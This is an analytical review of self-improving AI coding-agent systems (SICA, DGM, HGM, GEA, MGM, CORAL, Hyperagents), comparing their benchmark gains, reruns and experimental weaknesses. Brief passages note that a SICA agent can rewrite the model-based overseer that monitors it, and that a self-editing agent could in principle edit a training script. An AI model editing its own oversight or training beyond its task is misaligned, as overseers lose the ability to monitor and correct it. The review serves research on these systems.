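U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost / $10) + 0.25 × (1 − time / 300 seconds)

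and halved the result if the agent ran out of time after five minutes. This rule can reward the wrong thing. A correct fix that cost $2 but hit the time limit would get (0.5 + 0.2 + 0) / 2 = 0.35. A wrong answer that cost $1 and took one minute would get 0.225 + 0.2 = 0.425.

SICA's score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to a peak of 53% over 15 iterations, which cost about $7,000 in total. The score reached 38% at iteration 4, fell to 27% by iteration 8, recovered to 47%, and dropped to 27% again just before the peak. With only 50 tasks, one standard deviation is about 7 points, so some of this movement is noise. Robeyns and colleagues explain that the tight time limit held down the initial score, and that much of the early gain came from faster and cheaper file editing. The agent did improve under those conditions, but the gain would probably have been smaller with more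 time per task.

SICA gained little on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The initial agent used o3-mini for reasoning and averaged 76% across the two. On its own, o3-mini could score 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA. The main agent often just forwarded the question to o3-mini. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the reasoning aids SICA added sometimes interrupted a model that already reasoned well.

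SICA also struggled to come up with ideas that were both new and feasible. Early ideas shaped later ones, so an agent that began by changing how it cached open files might keep producing variations on caching. Keeping an archive and returning to neglected versions is meant to prevent this. DGM's highest-scorer version, which imitates SICA's rule, scored about 10 points lower than full DGM on SWE-bench. That gap is consistent with the archive preventing such repetition, although each result comes from a single run.

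### Judging an agent by its descendants

DGM and SICA both use an agent's test score to judge whether it would make a good parent, but a high-scoring agent may not be one. An agent might raise its score by adding long instructions for a common type of bug, which help with the tests but give later versions nothing to build on. An agent with a lower score but a better editing tool could produce better descendants.

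Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, measured how often this happens by comparing each agent's score in a finished search with the best score any of its descendants reached. A correlation of 1 would mean that an agent's score perfectly predicts its best descendant's score, and 0 would mean that it has no predictive value. For DGM's way of judging parents, the correlation was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot. For SICA's, it was 0.44 and 0.27. High scorers tend to have better descendants, but not reliably.

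Their system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), judges an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The clade score pools all their test results:

clade score = tasks solved by the clade / tasks attempted by the clade

Suppose two agents have each attempted 20 tasks, and each has two children that have done the same:

| Agent | Own result | First child | Second child | Clade score |
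|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 23 of 60 = 38% |
| D | 8 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 32 of 60 = 53% |

If the choice were only between these two, DGM's formula would pick agent C 73% of the time, because C has the higher score and both have two working children. HGM would usually pick agent D. A new agent has no descendants, so its clade score is its own score, and HGM differs from its predecessors only after agents have produced descendants.

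HGM picks agents by Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance trying new options against repeating good ones. For each agent, it draws a random number from a range of plausible success rates, which is wide when the agent's clade has few results and narrow when it has many. It then picks the agent with the highest draw. This is not always the agent with the highest clade score, since an agent with few results may just have been lucky or unlucky. As the budget runs out, HGM narrows all the ranges, so the search concentrates on the clades that have done best.

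HGM also assigns tests one task at a time and can stop testing an agent that keeps failing, while DGM runs each working child on at least 60 tasks before moving on. HGM creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. With 800 tests, that allows about 55 agents, compared with 13 if each agent were tested on 60 tasks.

HGM did best on both SWE-bench and Polyglot in a comparison that gave each method 800 tests and the same initial agent. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 modified the agents and the smaller GPT-5 mini solved the tasks, while two versions of Alibaba's open Qwen3-Coder model did the same jobs on Polyglot. The whole comparison cost about $5,000.

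| Method | SWE-bench, 60 tasks (start: 40.0%) | Processor-hours | Polyglot (start: 20.3%) | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 50.0% | Failed after 45% of the budget | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

HGM saves a lot of processor time, but some of the saving comes from running edits and tests in parallel, without waiting for each to finish, rather than from using clades. Its best agent was only slightly better than DGM's, solving 34 of the 60 SWE-bench tasks compared with 32. Wang and colleagues report one result per method, and the methods also differ in how they choose the final agent, so the comparison does not show how much the clade score contributed.

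A longer run gives better evidence that HGM improves agents. In that run, which used 8,000 tests and all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, HGM raised its agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the initial and evolved agents on the 207 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark, that are not in SWE-bench Verified. The initial agent solved 34.8% of them and the evolved one 40.1%. Both gains are about 15% of the starting score, so the improvement does not appear to come from overfitting.

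Wang and colleagues describe the result as human-level agent design. With the same model, SWE-agent, a leading human-built scaffold, solved 39.6% of the unseen tasks. HGM's agent solved one more task, which is not a meaningful lead.

### What later studies reproduced

Li and colleagues promise reproducible evidence in the subtitle of their paper on "recursive self-design", but they reproduce none of these results and take their figures for DGM from Zhang and colleagues' publication. They also provide a small experiment of their own, in which an agent rewrites itself and keeps a change only if the change helps it solve more of ten short programming problems. They had not completed a run with a real model when they published the paper.

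The actual reruns come from researchers who needed a baseline for a newer system. Wang and colleagues reran DGM and SICA, and Liu and colleagues reran HGM with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The results on SWE-bench Verified are easiest to compare side by side:

| System | Who ran it | Tasks | Initial agent | Best agent | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | Zhang and colleagues | 200 | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
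| SICA | Robeyns and colleagues | 50 | 17% | 53% | 36 |
| DGM | Wang and colleagues | 60 | 40.0% | 53.3% | 13.3 |
| SICA | Wang and colleagues | 60 | 40.0% | 50.0% | 10.0 |
| HGM | Wang and colleagues | 60 | 40.0% | 56.7% | 16.7 |
| HGM | Liu and colleagues | 60 | 68.3% | 73.3% | 5.0 |

All the searches found a better agent, so the basic result has held up across research groups and models. The gains are smaller when the initial agent is stronger. That may be because a better model benefits less from its scaffold, but the reruns were also allowed fewer tests. DGM's original run used at least three times as many as Wang and colleagues allowed, and Liu and colleagues allowed only 200. The gains also don't always shrink, since HGM raised the same Qwen model's score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 77.9%.

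Liu and colleagues also tested how well HGM's improvements carried over, with mixed results. The scaffold evolved on SWE-bench with Qwen also helped two other models, raising DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 50% to 60% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 45% to 70%. But the scaffold evolved on Polyglot barely helped with bug reports in other programming languages (41.7% to 43.3%), and did slightly worse than the initial agent on SWE-bench Pro, which has larger and harder projects (16.7% to 13.3%). Changes that small on a few dozen tasks may be noise, but they don't show a general improvement. Liu and colleagues were presenting a competing system and could afford few independent runs, so their figures for HGM are a useful check but not definitive.

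SWE-bench Verified's tasks are public, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge concerns that models may have seen some of them in training. This problem applies to all of these systems, but it affects the initial and evolved agents alike, so it casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on the gains.

### What people still fix by hand

In Li and colleagues' breakdown of DGM, the AI supplies the individual changes, while people supply the initial agent and its tools, the benchmark, the stages of testing, the rules for the archive and for choosing parents, and the sandbox that isolates the agents. People also wrote the diagnosing model's instructions, which include keeping tools general and avoiding loops that could run forever.

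An agent in SICA has more freedom. It can choose its own improvements and rewrite its sub-agents, its prompts and even the model-based overseer that monitors it. Robeyns and colleagues still set the utility formula and the rule that the best version makes the next round of changes. None of the three systems changes the model's weights, although Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent able to edit any code could in principle edit a training script and produce a new model.

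The agents can sometimes change how they improve within the limits people have set. One of HGM's agents rewrote itself to carry out several rounds of self-modification each time it was told to do one. But it could not decide which agents would have descendants or what would count as a better agent. To improve on DGM's search, Wang and colleagues themselves rewrote rules that DGM's agents could not edit, including how to pick a parent, when to test it, and which agent to keep at the end.

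## What does sharing experience between agents add?

In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a new tool helps only the agent that wrote it and that agent's descendants. An agent in another branch has to reinvent it, and if the search stops picking parents from the first branch, the tool spreads no further. Group-Evolving Agents (GEA), which Weng and colleagues published in February 2026, lets agents from different branches read each other's records before they rewrite themselves. GEA scored 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, while a DGM-style search that produced the same number of agents scored 56.7%. Sharing probably explains part of that gap, but the searches also differed in other ways.

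### How Group-Evolving Agents works

Each round begins with a choice of parents from the archive. GEA could use a group of any size, but Weng and colleagues used two, so each agent learned from only one other agent at a time. GEA ranks the archive by

score = α × √novelty

where α is the share of tasks an agent solves. Novelty depends on which tasks it solves. For any two agents, GEA calculates

distance = 1 − (tasks both solve) / √(tasks the first solves × tasks the second solves)

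If two agents each solve 25 tasks and have 20 of them in common, the distance is 1 − 20/25 = 0.20. If they have 24 in common, it is 0.04. An agent's novelty is its average distance from the four agents most similar to it.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Novelty | √novelty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 60% | 0.05 | 0.224 | 0.134 |
| F | 45% | 0.20 | 0.447 | 0.201 |

Weng and colleagues describe novelty as a mild bias, but in this example it puts agent F ahead of an agent that solves a third more tasks. GEA always selects the two highest scorers as parents, whereas DGM selects parents by weighted random sampling. GEA can still select different parents over time, because a parent whose children solve the same tasks gains close neighbours and loses novelty.

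The rest of the round has five steps:

1. GEA pools four kinds of trace from each parent: the past changes to its code, its attempted fix for one randomly chosen task that it failed, the log of that attempt with every tool call, and the test results.
2. OpenAI's o1 reads the whole pool and writes instructions for improving one parent's workflow, tools or prompts. It then does the same for the other parent.
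3. Each parent's code changes according to its own instructions, which produces two children.
4. Each child attempts 10 tasks. If it runs and solves at least one, it attempts 50 more, and the two best agents go on to all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.
5. Working children join the archive, as in DGM.

The agents exchange information but keep separate codebases. If one parent has a good debugging tool, the other parent's child gets a version written to fit its own code. In the baseline, which Weng and colleagues modelled on DGM, o1 reads the same four kinds of trace but from only one parent.

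### What the group achieved

The SWE-bench searches each produced 60 agents and cost about $13,000. The Polyglot searches each produced 40 agents and cost about $1,500.

| Measure | GEA | DGM-style baseline |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (start: 20.0%) | 71.0% | 56.7% |
| Polyglot (start: 38.2%) | 88.3% | 68.3% |
| Ancestors that contributed to the best SWE-bench agent | 17 | 9 |
| Key tools in the best SWE-bench agent, out of nine | 8 | 5 |
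| Average rounds needed to repair an inserted bug | 1.4 | 5.0 |

The tool count is the most direct evidence that sharing worked as Weng and colleagues intended. The baseline also discovered the four tools that its best agent lacked, but in other, isolated branches, so they never reached that agent. Five of the eight tools in GEA's best agent came from different parents.

The ancestor count is weaker evidence. Weng and colleagues report that GEA needed eight iterations to reach 71.0%, presumably meaning eight steps in the best agent's own line, since the whole search ran for 30. Counting the initial agent, two parents at each step would give 17 ancestors, while one parent at each step would give the baseline's figure of 9. A group of two could therefore produce the higher count even if the second parent never contributed anything useful.

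For the repair test, Weng and colleagues manually inserted a bug into an agent and counted how many rounds each method took to fix it. GEA could compare the broken agent with a working one from its original parent group, while the baseline had only the broken agent's traces. Over five trials, GEA needed one or two rounds and the baseline needed four to six. Sharing helps when one agent is broken and a close relative isn't, but it would help less with a flaw that every agent inherited from the first one.

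Weng and colleagues also compare GEA with human-designed scaffolds. OpenHands scored 71.8% on SWE-bench Verified, and Aider scored 52.0% on Polyglot. But both used GPT-5, while GEA's agents finished on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so these comparisons don't show which scaffold is better.

### How much of the gain comes from sharing?

GEA's agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, for the first 20 of the 30 SWE-bench rounds. For the last 10, they switched to the stronger Sonnet 4.5, which cost about three times as much per task. The baseline switched at the same point in its run, so the upgrade alone cannot explain why GEA finished ahead. But GEA's 51-point rise from the initial agent includes the effect of the upgrade.

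Weng and colleagues don't name the model behind GEA's 20.0% starting score. DGM's initial agent, which used the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also scored exactly 20.0%. Weng and colleagues built their code on DGM's and distribute it with stored results for the initial agent, so they may have reused DGM's score. They evidently didn't reuse it on Polyglot, where DGM started at 14.0% and GEA at 38.2%.

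If the 20.0% does come from the older model, the rise to 71.0% includes more than a year of progress in foundation models. *SWE-Exp* (Chen, Lin et al., 2025) lists scores for Claude 4 Sonnet, the predecessor of Sonnet 4.5, in human-written scaffolds. That model solved 66.6% of SWE-bench Verified with SWE-agent, 70.4% with OpenHands and 70.8% with SWE-Search. Sonnet 4.5 might therefore have come close to 71% in an ordinary scaffold without any evolution.

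Weng and colleagues ran the initial and evolved agents on the same models, and the evolved agent scored higher with every GPT and Claude model they tried, so the evolved scaffold did add something. They attribute the best agent's improvement to seven code changes. The largest gain, 22 points, came from a new way of handling tests. The seven gains add up to 60 points, but the agent improved by only 51, so the individual figures are at best approximate. One change, credited with 10 points, is named after docutils, a Python documentation library, which suggests a fix for particular projects more than a general improvement.

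The switch of models also makes it harder to tell whether sharing experience accelerates improvement. GEA pulled away from the baseline in the middle and late rounds, and Weng and colleagues suggest on their project page that sharing "unlocks compounding gains over time". They attribute this to the archive having built up enough variety by then for agents to combine. But the run switched to a stronger model two-thirds of the way through, and a stronger model may make better use of other agents' logs. A run with one model throughout would separate the two explanations.

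### Different tasks and an unknown number of runs

The two headline scores on SWE-bench Verified seem to come from different sets of tasks. GEA's best agent scored 71.0%, which is 355 out of 500 and impossible on 60 tasks, so it apparently attempted the whole benchmark. The baseline's best agent scored 56.7%, which is 34 out of 60. No single run on 500 tasks can produce that score, because it would take 283.5 solved tasks, so this agent apparently attempted only a sample. At the prices Weng and colleagues give, testing it on all 500 tasks would have cost about $3,100.

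One of the two scores comes from only 60 tasks, so the standard error of the 14-point gap is nearly 7 points, and chance could account for a good part of it. Weng and colleagues also emphasise that even the fifth-best GEA agent beat the best baseline agent. The small sample weakens this result too, because the two agents solved 35 (58.3%) and 34 of the 60 tasks.

The Polyglot comparison is better. Both final scores fit a set of 60 tasks, with 53 solved by GEA's agent and 41 by the baseline's. Weng and colleagues used 10 Polyglot tasks to guide the search and kept the other 50 apart, so most of the score comes from tasks that did not steer the evolution. (The starting score of 38.2% fits 86 of the full 225 tasks and no whole number out of 60, so the gain from start to finish again mixes two sets.)

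Weng and colleagues report one score per method, without the spread or the number of times they ran each search. Three runs of the original DGM on Polyglot had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If GEA and its baseline vary about as much, a 20-point gap between them is far too large to be luck. They may not, because the models and task sets were different.

Even a reliable gap could have causes other than sharing. GEA chooses parents by a different rule from the baseline's, and it shows o1 two failed tasks for each change instead of one. The agents might have improved because GEA chose better parents, or because o1 saw more evidence, whether or not it came from different agents. To isolate the effect of sharing, one could keep GEA's choice of parents but show o1 two failures by the same parent. Weng and colleagues report no such test, but the developers of another system ran a similar one.

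### Does sharing help on an equal budget?

Sharing usually comes with extra computation, since several agents do more work than one. Liu and colleagues controlled for this in the Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM), the system they compared with HGM. Two other projects share experience between agents that don't change their own code. *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had four agents work on the same problem with shared notes, and SWE-Exp stores lessons from earlier bug fixes.

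| Experiment | With sharing | Without sharing | Equal budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEA, SWE-bench Verified | 71.0% | 56.7% | Same number of agents, but another way of choosing parents and apparently other tasks |
| GEA, Polyglot | 88.3% | 68.3% | Same number of agents, but another way of choosing parents |
| MGM, Polyglot | 93.2% | 74.6% | Yes, 200 task attempts each |
| CORAL, kernel task (lower is better) | 1,103 cycles | 1,350 cycles | No, 596 evaluations compared with 56 |
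| SWE-Exp, SWE-bench Verified | 42.0% | 37.8% | No, the lessons required an extra pass over the benchmark |

#### Mendel Gödel Machine

MGM keeps HGM's method of choosing parents but changes what an agent reads before it edits itself. The agent may read one of its own failures, as in DGM and HGM, or compare two of its own attempts at different tasks, which may reveal a recurring weakness. It may also compare its attempt at a task with an attempt by an agent from another lineage. Only this last kind of edit involves sharing. The failing agent reads the other's log and works out how to adapt what helped, without any code being spliced from one agent into another. To make such comparisons possible, MGM gives priority to testing agents on tasks that some agent has already failed.

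Liu and colleagues explain the expected benefit with a simple model. An agent has many parts, each either sound or faulty, and solves a task only if all the parts the task needs are sound. The chance that an edit repairs a fault is

p = s × (faulty parts among the suspects / all suspects)

where s is the chance of a successful repair once the agent has picked a faulty part. Suppose a task needs five parts and two of them are faulty. After one failure, all five are suspects, so the agent picks a faulty part 40% of the time. If the log of an agent that solved the task clears two of the sound parts, the figure rises to 67%. Liu and colleagues also ran simulations, but they set the size of this advantage themselves. With the advantage at zero, MGM did no better than HGM. The model gives a reason why comparison could help, and only experiments with real agents can show that it does.

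In those experiments, every search used the same Qwen model, the same initial agent and 200 task attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, MGM reached 78.3% and HGM 73.3%, a difference of three tasks. On Polyglot, MGM reached 93.2% and HGM 77.9%, but MGM fell to 74.6% without the comparisons between lineages. That drop is the cleanest evidence that sharing helps, because the budget stayed the same and the agents lost only their access to one another.

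The size of the effect is much less certain. Without sharing, MGM scored slightly below HGM, by about two tasks, even though it could still compare an agent's own attempts and HGM can neither do that nor share experience. Extra evidence should not make the agent worse, so the difference is probably noise.

Removing the comparisons within a single agent also lowered the score, to 79.7%. The two reduced versions differ by only about three tasks, so an agent may gain nearly as much from re-examining its own failures as from another agent's experience. The same could be true of GEA.

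The benefits did carry over to new tasks. The scaffold MGM evolved on Polyglot raised its score on SWE-bench Pro from 16.7% to 26.7%, and on bug reports in several programming languages from 41.7% to 55.0%. HGM's scaffold made almost no difference on either benchmark. These results come from single scaffolds tested on small samples, but they suggest that agents learned something more general from comparing attempts.

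#### CORAL

The agents in CORAL are copies of Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6. Each has its own working copy of the program it is trying to improve. All can read and write three shared folders, one for past attempts and their scores, one for notes, and one for reusable procedures or scripts. CORAL prompts an agent to write a note after every evaluation, organise the shared notes after every ten, and try a different approach after five evaluations without progress.

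CORAL's hardest test was a programming problem from Anthropic: make a small program (a kernel) finish in as few processor cycles as possible. The unoptimised program takes 147,734 cycles, and the best previously known solution took 1,363. One CORAL agent reduced this to 1,350, and four agents working together reduced it to 1,103.

The single agent reached its best result after 56 evaluations and the group after 596, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing. Qu and colleagues therefore also compared the group with the best of four agents that worked alone. The group won on all three problems tested, and the researchers conclude that extra computation can't explain the gain. But four solo runs of 56 evaluations total only 224, less than half of what the group used, so the control matches the number of agents but perhaps not the amount of work. The solo agents may still have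 had little to gain from more evaluations, because the researchers let runs on the hardest problems continue until progress stopped.

According to the logs, the agents did use each other's work. On the kernel problem, 36% of attempts started from another agent's version, and 17% of those set a new best score, compared with 9% of all attempts. About two-thirds of all new best scores came from attempts that started from another agent's version. That figure is weaker evidence for sharing than it sounds, because agents that simply built on the leading version would produce much the same result. The four agents were about equally productive, so the leading version at any time would belong to another agent about three-quarters of the time.

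Notes also helped an agent that worked alone. When Qu and colleagues stopped the single agent from writing notes and scripts, its result on the kernel problem worsened from 1,350 to 1,601 cycles. On this problem, writing notes and scripts therefore saved the single agent 251 cycles, about as many as the 247 saved by adding three more agents.

Qu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 11 smaller problems with an open model, MiniMax M2.5. Four agents beat one on every problem, but by less than 3% on seven of them. The time limit was the same in both cases, so four agents could do about four times as much work.

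#### SWE-Exp

SWE-Exp passes written lessons from one attempt to the next. Chen and colleagues first ran an existing agent, SWE-Search, on SWE-bench Verified and recorded which attempts succeeded. A language model then turned each attempt into short lessons about how to understand the problem and change the code. One lesson is that a method with optional parameters should work whether or not the caller supplies them. When a new bug report arrives, SWE-Exp finds the ten most similar past problems, picks the most useful one, and rewrites its lesson to fit the new report. To prevent leaks, it leaves out lessons from later bugs in the same project.

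With the model DeepSeek-V3, the agent solved 37.8% of tasks without lessons and 42.0% with one lesson per task, a difference of 21 tasks out of 500. Both runs used the same agent and model, but the lessons came from an earlier pass over the whole benchmark, which took extra computation. A fair control would use that computation for second attempts without lessons. Which tasks the agent solves also varies a good deal from run to run. When Chen and colleagues tried five settings, with zero to four lessons per task, the agent solved roughly 190 to 210 tasks in each, but only 131 tasks were solved under all five. They see this as a sign that different lessons help solve different bugs, although some of the variation would also appear if they repeated the same setting, because the model's output is partly random.

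Some of the lessons also include information that did not come from agents' experience. Chen and colleagues print one that explains what can be learned about the right solution from the reference patch, the fix that the project's developers wrote. Agents that learned only from each other would not have this information.

On a sample of 75 tasks, the success rate rose as the store of lessons grew to about 300, then barely changed. Chen and colleagues suggest that by then the lessons covered most of the common kinds of bug. One would expect this plateau if lessons help agents fix bugs but don't help them find better lessons.

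### When shared memory makes agents worse

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a mistake in an agent's memory can return after someone deletes it. Suppose an agent stores the false lesson that a project's tests always hang. It stops running tests, so its logs contain many attempts without test runs. When the agent later draws lessons from those logs, it may again conclude that it should skip the tests, even if someone has deleted the original lesson.

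They compared several kinds of memory over ten rounds of learning, with a frozen model and held-out tasks. An agent could keep only the logs of its attempts, only the lessons it drew from them, or both. In the design that Wang and colleagues propose, the agent keeps the logs, writes fresh lessons for the current task if they seem useful, and throws the lessons away afterwards. The results on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments in text form, vary a great deal with the model:

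| What the agent keeps | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.4% | 27.2% | 44.2% |
| Logs | 20.0% | 43.8% | 51.7% |
| Lessons | 18.9% | 34.0% | 46.7% |
| Logs and lessons | 7.2% | 36.3% | 56.3% |
| Logs, with temporary lessons | 30.6% | 52.6% | 54.1% |

Keeping both logs and lessons was the best option for agents using the strongest of the three models, but it was worse than having no memory for agents using the weakest. Temporary lessons beat logs alone for all three models, and Wang and colleagues found the same on two other benchmarks. These averages over three runs show that stored lessons can do harm, but not that recurring errors cause it. Wang and colleagues' only evidence for that cause is an association between earlier lessons and later ones.

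When agents learn from a shared store instead of only their own past, one agent's bad lesson could reach all the others. GEA has some protection, because its pool consists of logs, code changes and test results, and o1 writes new instructions every round. A bad idea can still persist in an agent's code, but the tests may expose it. VentureBeat quotes Weng and Wang, two of GEA's developers, as warning that blind sharing could add noise in fields such as creative writing, where results are harder to score. They expect such fields to need stronger filters on what agents share.

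A correct memory can also be a poor example for the current task. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes this problem in stored attempts that look similar to the task, and proposes deleting records that agents rarely retrieve and records that have seldom helped.

Relevance was also a problem in SWE-Exp. Its success rate fell from 42.0% with one lesson per task to 39.8% with two and 39.0% with four. Chen and colleagues also noticed that the agent in early versions kept following a lesson after it had read enough of the code to know better. It did best when it had the lesson as background and was free to ignore it. A growing pool of experience is therefore useful only if agents can pick out the few items that matter.

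None of these experiments directly measures how much variety a population loses by sharing, but there is a hint in the GEA family tree. GEA's best agent had 17 ancestors and its top five together had only 18, so all five came from practically the same family. The baseline's best agent had 9 ancestors and its top five together had 16, so its leading agents came from more separate lines. GEA's three best agents also share their three largest improvements. Successful sharing should produce this pattern in the short run, but it leaves less variety near the top of the archive to combine in later rounds.

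CORAL's agents also had much in common. Qu and colleagues compared the keywords that agents used to describe their strategies. On the kernel problem, any two agents had on average 43% of their combined keywords in common. If their lists are equally long, each agent shares about 60% of its keywords with the other, so less than half of its vocabulary is unique, not more than half as Qu and colleagues infer. All four agents also ended at 1,103 cycles. Qu and colleagues don't report the keyword overlap for agents working alone, so we can't tell whether agents would have stayed more varied without the shared folders. They see the similarity as a limitation, since all their agents start out identical and have access to the same information, and they suggest giving each one a different role or some private information.

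## Do the agents become better at improving agents?

The evolved agents in the last two sections solve more tasks than the agents they descend from, but they are not necessarily better at improving agents. Researchers have rarely tested directly whether they are. The clearest positive result is in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). An improver that had evolved on other tasks raised a new agent's score from 0 to 0.62, while the original improver usually failed to raise it. Part of the gain came from getting the agent to answer in the right format. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an evolved agent improved other agents about as well as a human-built one, but the test was too small to show which was better.

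### What a swap test can separate

A swap test compares an earlier and a later improver by giving both the same starting agent and budget. Without this test, it can be unclear whether a run's gains come from changes in the agent or in the improver, because both change together.

Suppose the first improver in a run adds 10 points to the starting agent, and the last improver adds 4 points to a much stronger agent. The run supplies only two of the four numbers in this table:

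| | Starting agent | Late agent |
|---|---|---|
| First improver | 10 | ? |
| Last improver | ? | 4 |

The two improvers may be equally good, and the late agent may just be harder to improve. In that case, the first improver would also add 4 points to the late agent, and the last would add 10 to the starting agent. But the last improver may instead be twice as good as the first. It would then add 20 points to the starting agent, while the first would add only 2 to the late one. The run is consistent with both explanations.

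Chen and colleagues prove that if each agent always comes with the same improver, no number of reruns of the loop can distinguish between the two explanations, because every run repeats the same pairings. A swap test adds a missing pairing by giving the last improver the starting agent. The starting agents must be identical, since two agents with equal scores may not be equally easy to improve. A test with one starting agent shows only which improver is better for that agent, so a general claim needs tests with several.

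A better final agent is weak evidence that agents have become better at improving agents. On SWE-bench, an agent's own score in the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) had a correlation of only 0.29 with the best score among its descendants. A comparison with a fixed improver is more direct evidence, but DGM's 11-point lead in that comparison could have come from the different agents that the two searches reached.

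An agent that can edit itself doesn't necessarily become better at improving agents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a "hyper agent" that rewrites its own instructions and those of a second agent, which designs optimisation algorithms. According to Chen and colleagues, the system beat a rival method that used the same number of tokens (the units of text a model processes). This result supports the system as a whole, but the test didn't compare early and late versions of the hyper agent, so it doesn't show whether the hyper agent became better at improving agents.

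### How Hyperagents makes the improver editable

Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune, who helped create DGM, published Hyperagents in March 2026 with colleagues at Meta and several universities. In DGM, a fixed procedure decided what the agents should change, so the agents could get better at self-modification only by getting better at coding. That can work when their tasks are coding tasks. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, an agent that learned to write better poetry would not necessarily get better at editing its own code.

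A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the task, and the meta agent edits the program, including the meta agent's own code. In this report's terms, the meta agent is the improver. It starts with only a command shell, a file editor and an instruction to modify any part of the code. It can read earlier agents' results and the number of iterations left, but nobody tells it what to fix.

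The full system, DGM-Hyperagents (DGM-H), keeps DGM's archive and a similar rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues ran it for 100 iterations on two kinds of task at once:

- **Paper review:** predict whether a machine-learning conference accepted a paper.
- **Robot rewards:** write the reward function that trains a simulated four-legged robot. During the search the robot had to walk forward, and in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible.

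The table gives the median test score over five runs, with a 95% bootstrap interval, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the runs. With only five runs, the standard bootstrap interval extends from the lowest score to the highest.

| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM-H | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| DGM-H with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
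| DGM-H without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Existing human-written solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The zeros for paper review make the gain look larger than it is. The initial agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Since the only possible answers are accept and reject, random guesses in the right format would score about 0.5, so DGM-H's advantage over guessing is about 0.2. The testing rules also magnified formatting failures, because an agent that got no reviews right on a small first set received zero on all remaining tasks, including the robot tasks.

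DGM-H did much better than the version with a fixed meta agent, which suggests that editing the meta agent helped. But the typical run with a fixed meta agent never solved the formatting problem in paper review, so the two versions were soon working on very different agents. DGM-H at least matched the hand-adapted DGM, whose instructions engineers had rewritten for each task, but its lead is not statistically significant.

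Making the improver editable brought no clear advantage in coding, where DGM's fixed procedure already suited the task. With the original DGM's settings and 80 iterations, DGM-H raised its score on the full Polyglot benchmark from 0.084 to 0.267 (0.231–0.280). The original DGM had improved from 0.142 to 0.307.

### Moving the improver to a new kind of task

To measure the improver separately, Zhang and colleagues define a score called improvement@k, or imp@k. A meta agent gets a starting task agent and may produce up to k new agents from it and its descendants. Validation tasks pick out the best of these, and then

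imp@k = test score of the best new agent − test score of the starting agent

The meta agent stays fixed during the test. Otherwise a poor one could improve itself partway through, and the score would no longer measure how good an improver it was at the start.

Zhang and colleagues used imp@50 on a third kind of task, grading solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The hyperagents had evolved on paper review and robot rewards and had never seen this task. From each of the five earlier runs, the researchers took the hyperagent whose descendants had improved most in the fewest steps and transferred its task agent, its meta agent, or both. For the original DGM, they transferred whole agents from the more successful, hand-adapted runs.

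| System | Transferred from earlier runs | imp@50 |
|---|---|---|
| DGM | Nothing | 0.0 (0.0–0.0) |
| DGM | Whole agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.010) |
| DGM-H | Nothing | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
| DGM-H | Task agent only | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) |
| DGM-H | Meta agent only | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
| DGM-H | Both | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

Comparing "nothing" with "meta agent only" for DGM-H amounts to a swap test, because both conditions start from the same task agent and run for 50 iterations, and only the improver differs. The intervals are so far apart that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Chen and colleagues did not count Hyperagents as a swap test because the version they examined moved the task agent along with the meta agent. The version dated November 2026 moves them separately.

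The result shows that the earlier runs produced better improvers, at least for this starting agent. It doesn't show that improvers got steadily better as the runs went on, because Zhang and colleagues selected hyperagents for their successful descendants. The comparison also matches the number of iterations but not necessarily the amount of computation, since an improver that consults a long memory may use more in each iteration.

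Here too, some of the 0.62 comes from repairing formatting, because the starting grader scored zero for answering in the wrong format. The original meta agent could evidently overcome this problem in some circumstances, since its results ranged from no gain to 0.560 when it was given an evolved task agent. A swap test that started from a working grader would show whether the evolved improver is also better at harder improvements.

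In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues started an evolved meta agent from ProofAutoGrader, a working grader written by people, and ran the system for 200 iterations. The test score rose from 0.670 to 0.700, and accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 0.561 to 0.601. To tell whether the meta agent's evolution contributed to this gain, one would have to give the original meta agent the same grader and 200 iterations, then compare the results.

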